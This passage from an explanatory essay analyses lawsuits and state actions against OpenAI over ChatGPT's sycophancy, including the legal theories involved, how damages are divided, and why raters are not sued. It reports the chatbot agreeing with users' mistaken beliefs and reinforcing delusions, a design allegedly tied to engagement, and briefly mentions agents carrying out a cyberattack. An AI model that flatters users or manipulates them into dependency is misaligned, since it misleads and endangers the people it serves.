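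Gemini's reply to Brooks is weaker evidence of a safer design than it looks. Brooks was presenting his theory to Gemini for the first time, whereas ChatGPT's replies followed weeks of enthusiastic conversation. A fairer comparison would test both chatbots on the same theory, first in new conversations and then after the same long history.

These claims also depend on ChatGPT being a product. OpenAI could argue that it provides a service, or that the chatbot's answers are speech. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the judge in an earlier case against Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, let most of the family's claims proceed. She also rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output. That was an early ruling by a federal judge, and California's state courts don't have to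 follow it.

A negligence claim is closer to ordinary blame. The plaintiff must show that the company owed her a duty of care, breached that duty, and so caused a kind of harm the company could have foreseen. The research published before April 2025 and the doubts of OpenAI's own testers are relevant to this claim.

A failure-to-warn claim concerns risks that a company knew or should have known about but didn't disclose. Brooks says he received no warning. But a plaintiff usually has to show that a warning would have made a difference, so OpenAI could cite Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that warning labels hardly helped. That would mean arguing that its product misleads even people who know about the danger, which would help plaintiffs who say the design is defective.

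### OpenAI's answer and the division of damages

OpenAI answered the Raines' complaint on 25 November 2025, arguing that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm "in whole or in part", according to TechSpot. It said that he had broken its terms of use, which prohibit asking for advice about suicide, and that the terms also tell users not to rely on ChatGPT as their only source of truth. According to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), the company added that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI "tries to find fault in everyone else", Carrier Management (2025) reported.

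OpenAI was blaming Adam for how he used the chatbot, not users in general for how they had rated its answers.

The words "in part" matter because a court can divide responsibility. In apportionment, a jury assigns each party a percentage of the fault, and the injured person can't recover her own percentage. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the rest from any one defendant, who may then ask the others to contribute. In California negligence cases, defendants are jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills and lost earnings, but each pays only its own share of the damages for pain, grief and distress.

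Suppose a flattering chatbot contributes to a user's breakdown, which costs her $600,000 in earnings and treatment. A jury values her distress at another $400,000. It finds the laboratory 70% at fault, a company that supplied preference data 10%, and the user 20%, so she can recover at most $800,000.

| Rule | Laboratory owes if the data company can't pay | Data company owes if the laboratory can't pay |
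|---|---|---|
| Joint liability for all losses | $800,000 | $800,000 |
| California's mixed rule | $760,000 | $520,000 |
| Each pays only its own share | $700,000 | $100,000 |

In the middle row, either company can owe the full $480,000 of recoverable economic losses, plus its own share of the $400,000. A data company with a tenth of the fault could therefore pay more than half the damages. Rules like this protect injured people when a defendant has no money, and give plaintiffs a reason to sue whichever company has the most.

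A company can hardly reduce damages by arguing that the injured person misused its chatbot if that person never used it. In *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), for example, a woman suing OpenAI alleges that ChatGPT helped reinforce her stalker's delusion. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*, she says that OpenAI knew he was dangerous. One of her claims is negligent entrustment, which traditionally covers people who lend a car to someone they know to be an unsafe driver. A jury could still assign part of the fault to the stalker.

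### What the states are asking for

State governments began by warning companies. In December 2025, dozens of attorneys general wrote to OpenAI and other AI companies about sycophantic and delusional outputs and asked for better safeguards. A letter can't compel a company to act, but it makes it harder for the company to say later that it didn't know about the problem.

On 12 June 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that the states demanded records on sycophancy and on how the company keeps users engaged. OpenAI said it took the states' concerns seriously and intended to engage constructively. The subpoena doesn't accuse anyone of breaking the law, but the records could show how much weight OpenAI gave to users' approval.

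The Florida Attorney General's Office had already sued OpenAI in *Office of the Attorney General, State of Florida v. OpenAI Global, LLC* (2026). It alleges that the company designed sycophancy to draw users into longer conversations, and that these conversations brought it more training data, more paid subscriptions and a higher market value. Florida is therefore describing flattery as a deliberate feature, whereas the evidence about the April 2025 update suggests negligence. Florida doesn't have to prove intent for its negligence and product liability claims, but it also accuses Altman of "reckless and willful conduct", which is a more serious charge.

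Some of Florida's evidence is weak. Its lawyers cite a Washington Post analysis in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no", but that doesn't show flattery unless the users were wrong. They also say ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of its communications with him, but Brooks's complaint gives that figure for a single conversation and notes that the rate varied between conversations.

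Florida also claims that ChatGPT is a public nuisance, which The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman* calls an unusual approach. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as health or safety. Governments have traditionally used the doctrine against problems like polluted water and blocked roads. It could suit cases about flattery because a state can complain about harm to the public as a whole without tracing each user's injury. The main remedy is an order to end the nuisance, so the claim concerns a duty to correct the problem as much as blame for it.

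On 14 October 2026, eight more states sued OpenAI in their own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states coordinated the suits and share lawyers. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, and they cite sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulates users to increase engagement and build dependency. A state could therefore win by showing that OpenAI misled consumers, without proving what made ChatGPT flatter them.

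According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states want penalties, damages and court orders requiring OpenAI to change how ChatGPT works. In response, the company cited its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users. Those measures may address some of the allegations about children, but they do little for adults when a chatbot agrees with their mistakes.

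In November 2026, the California Attorney General's Office filed *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, which focuses on a cyberattack that OpenAI's experimental agents carried out in July. The suit also alleges a public nuisance, but flattery is not central to the case.

| Action | Against whom | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Adam Raine's parents, August 2025 | OpenAI, Altman, unnamed employees and investors | OpenAI has denied that ChatGPT caused the death |
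| Seven private suits, November 2025 | OpenAI and Altman | No reported verdict; California has combined many similar suits into one coordinated proceeding |
| Attorneys general's letter, December 2025 | OpenAI and other AI companies | A warning, not a legal claim |
| Florida, June 2026 | OpenAI and Altman | Awaiting decision in state court |
| 42-state subpoena, June 2026 | OpenAI | Under investigation |
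| Eight states, October 2026 | OpenAI | Awaiting decisions in eight state courts |
| California, November 2026 | OpenAI and unnamed defendants | Newly filed, and not about flattery |

### Why nobody has sued the raters

None of the complaints filed by the Raines, Brooks, Doe, Florida or California names a leaderboard, data company or rater as a defendant. The same is true of three other private suits, *Jacob Lee Irwin v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) and *Kristie Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026). Accounts of the eight state suits do not mention such a defendant either.

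The Raines sued others besides OpenAI. They say they chose defendants with "the most direct and tangible roles" in designing and releasing GPT-4o, and they included placeholders for up to ten employees and ten investors whose names they didn't yet know. They allege that these investors pressed OpenAI to release the model early, knowing this would cut safety testing short. Someone who never worked on the model can therefore become a defendant if a plaintiff can allege that he had both influence and knowledge, but raters generally had very little of either.

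Most votes are anonymous, so a plaintiff who wanted to sue a rater would first have to identify her. The plaintiff would then have to show that the rater owed a duty to a stranger and breached it by saying which answer she preferred. Even if the plaintiff won, the damages would make little sense. Suppose the jury in the earlier example assigned a combined 1% of the fault to 550,000 raters who had each voted once for agreement. A rater who paid only her own share would owe less than 2 cents, but under joint liability she could owe $480,000.

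Companies that supply preference data are more realistic defendants, because they have contracts, money and some control over the instructions annotators follow. But a firm that supplies a sound component isn't usually liable for a defect that arises when another company builds it into a product. Accurate records of what people liked may count as a sound component, even if a laboratory trains on them badly. A plaintiff would have a better case against a contractor that helped design the training, or that knew the risk and still wrote guidelines rewarding false agreement.

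A claim against Arena would probably fail on causation. OpenAI's accounts of the April update don't mention the leaderboard, and most people who use ChatGPT have presumably never looked at it. Arena could also argue that its rankings are protected speech. Arena says only that the rankings measure preference. If it had told a business that they measured accuracy, and the business chose a model because of its rank and lost money through the model's flattery, that business might be the best plaintiff.

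### What the choice of defendants shows

The plaintiffs have sued OpenAI, which trained, tested and released the model, rather than raters or leaderboards. This fits the view that laboratories are chiefly to blame, but it is little evidence that raters and leaderboards did nothing wrong. Lawyers would probably sue OpenAI even if thousands of raters had been careless, because it has the money to pay damages and only it can obey an order to change ChatGPT.

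A win for the plaintiffs wouldn't necessarily settle OpenAI's moral responsibility either, since strict liability doesn't depend on carelessness. A finding of negligence would come closer to a moral judgment, because the jury would have to decide what a reasonable company would have done with the warnings OpenAI had. A settlement might leave both questions open. There is a recent precedent for settling, since Meta had agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety before the eight states sued OpenAI (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).
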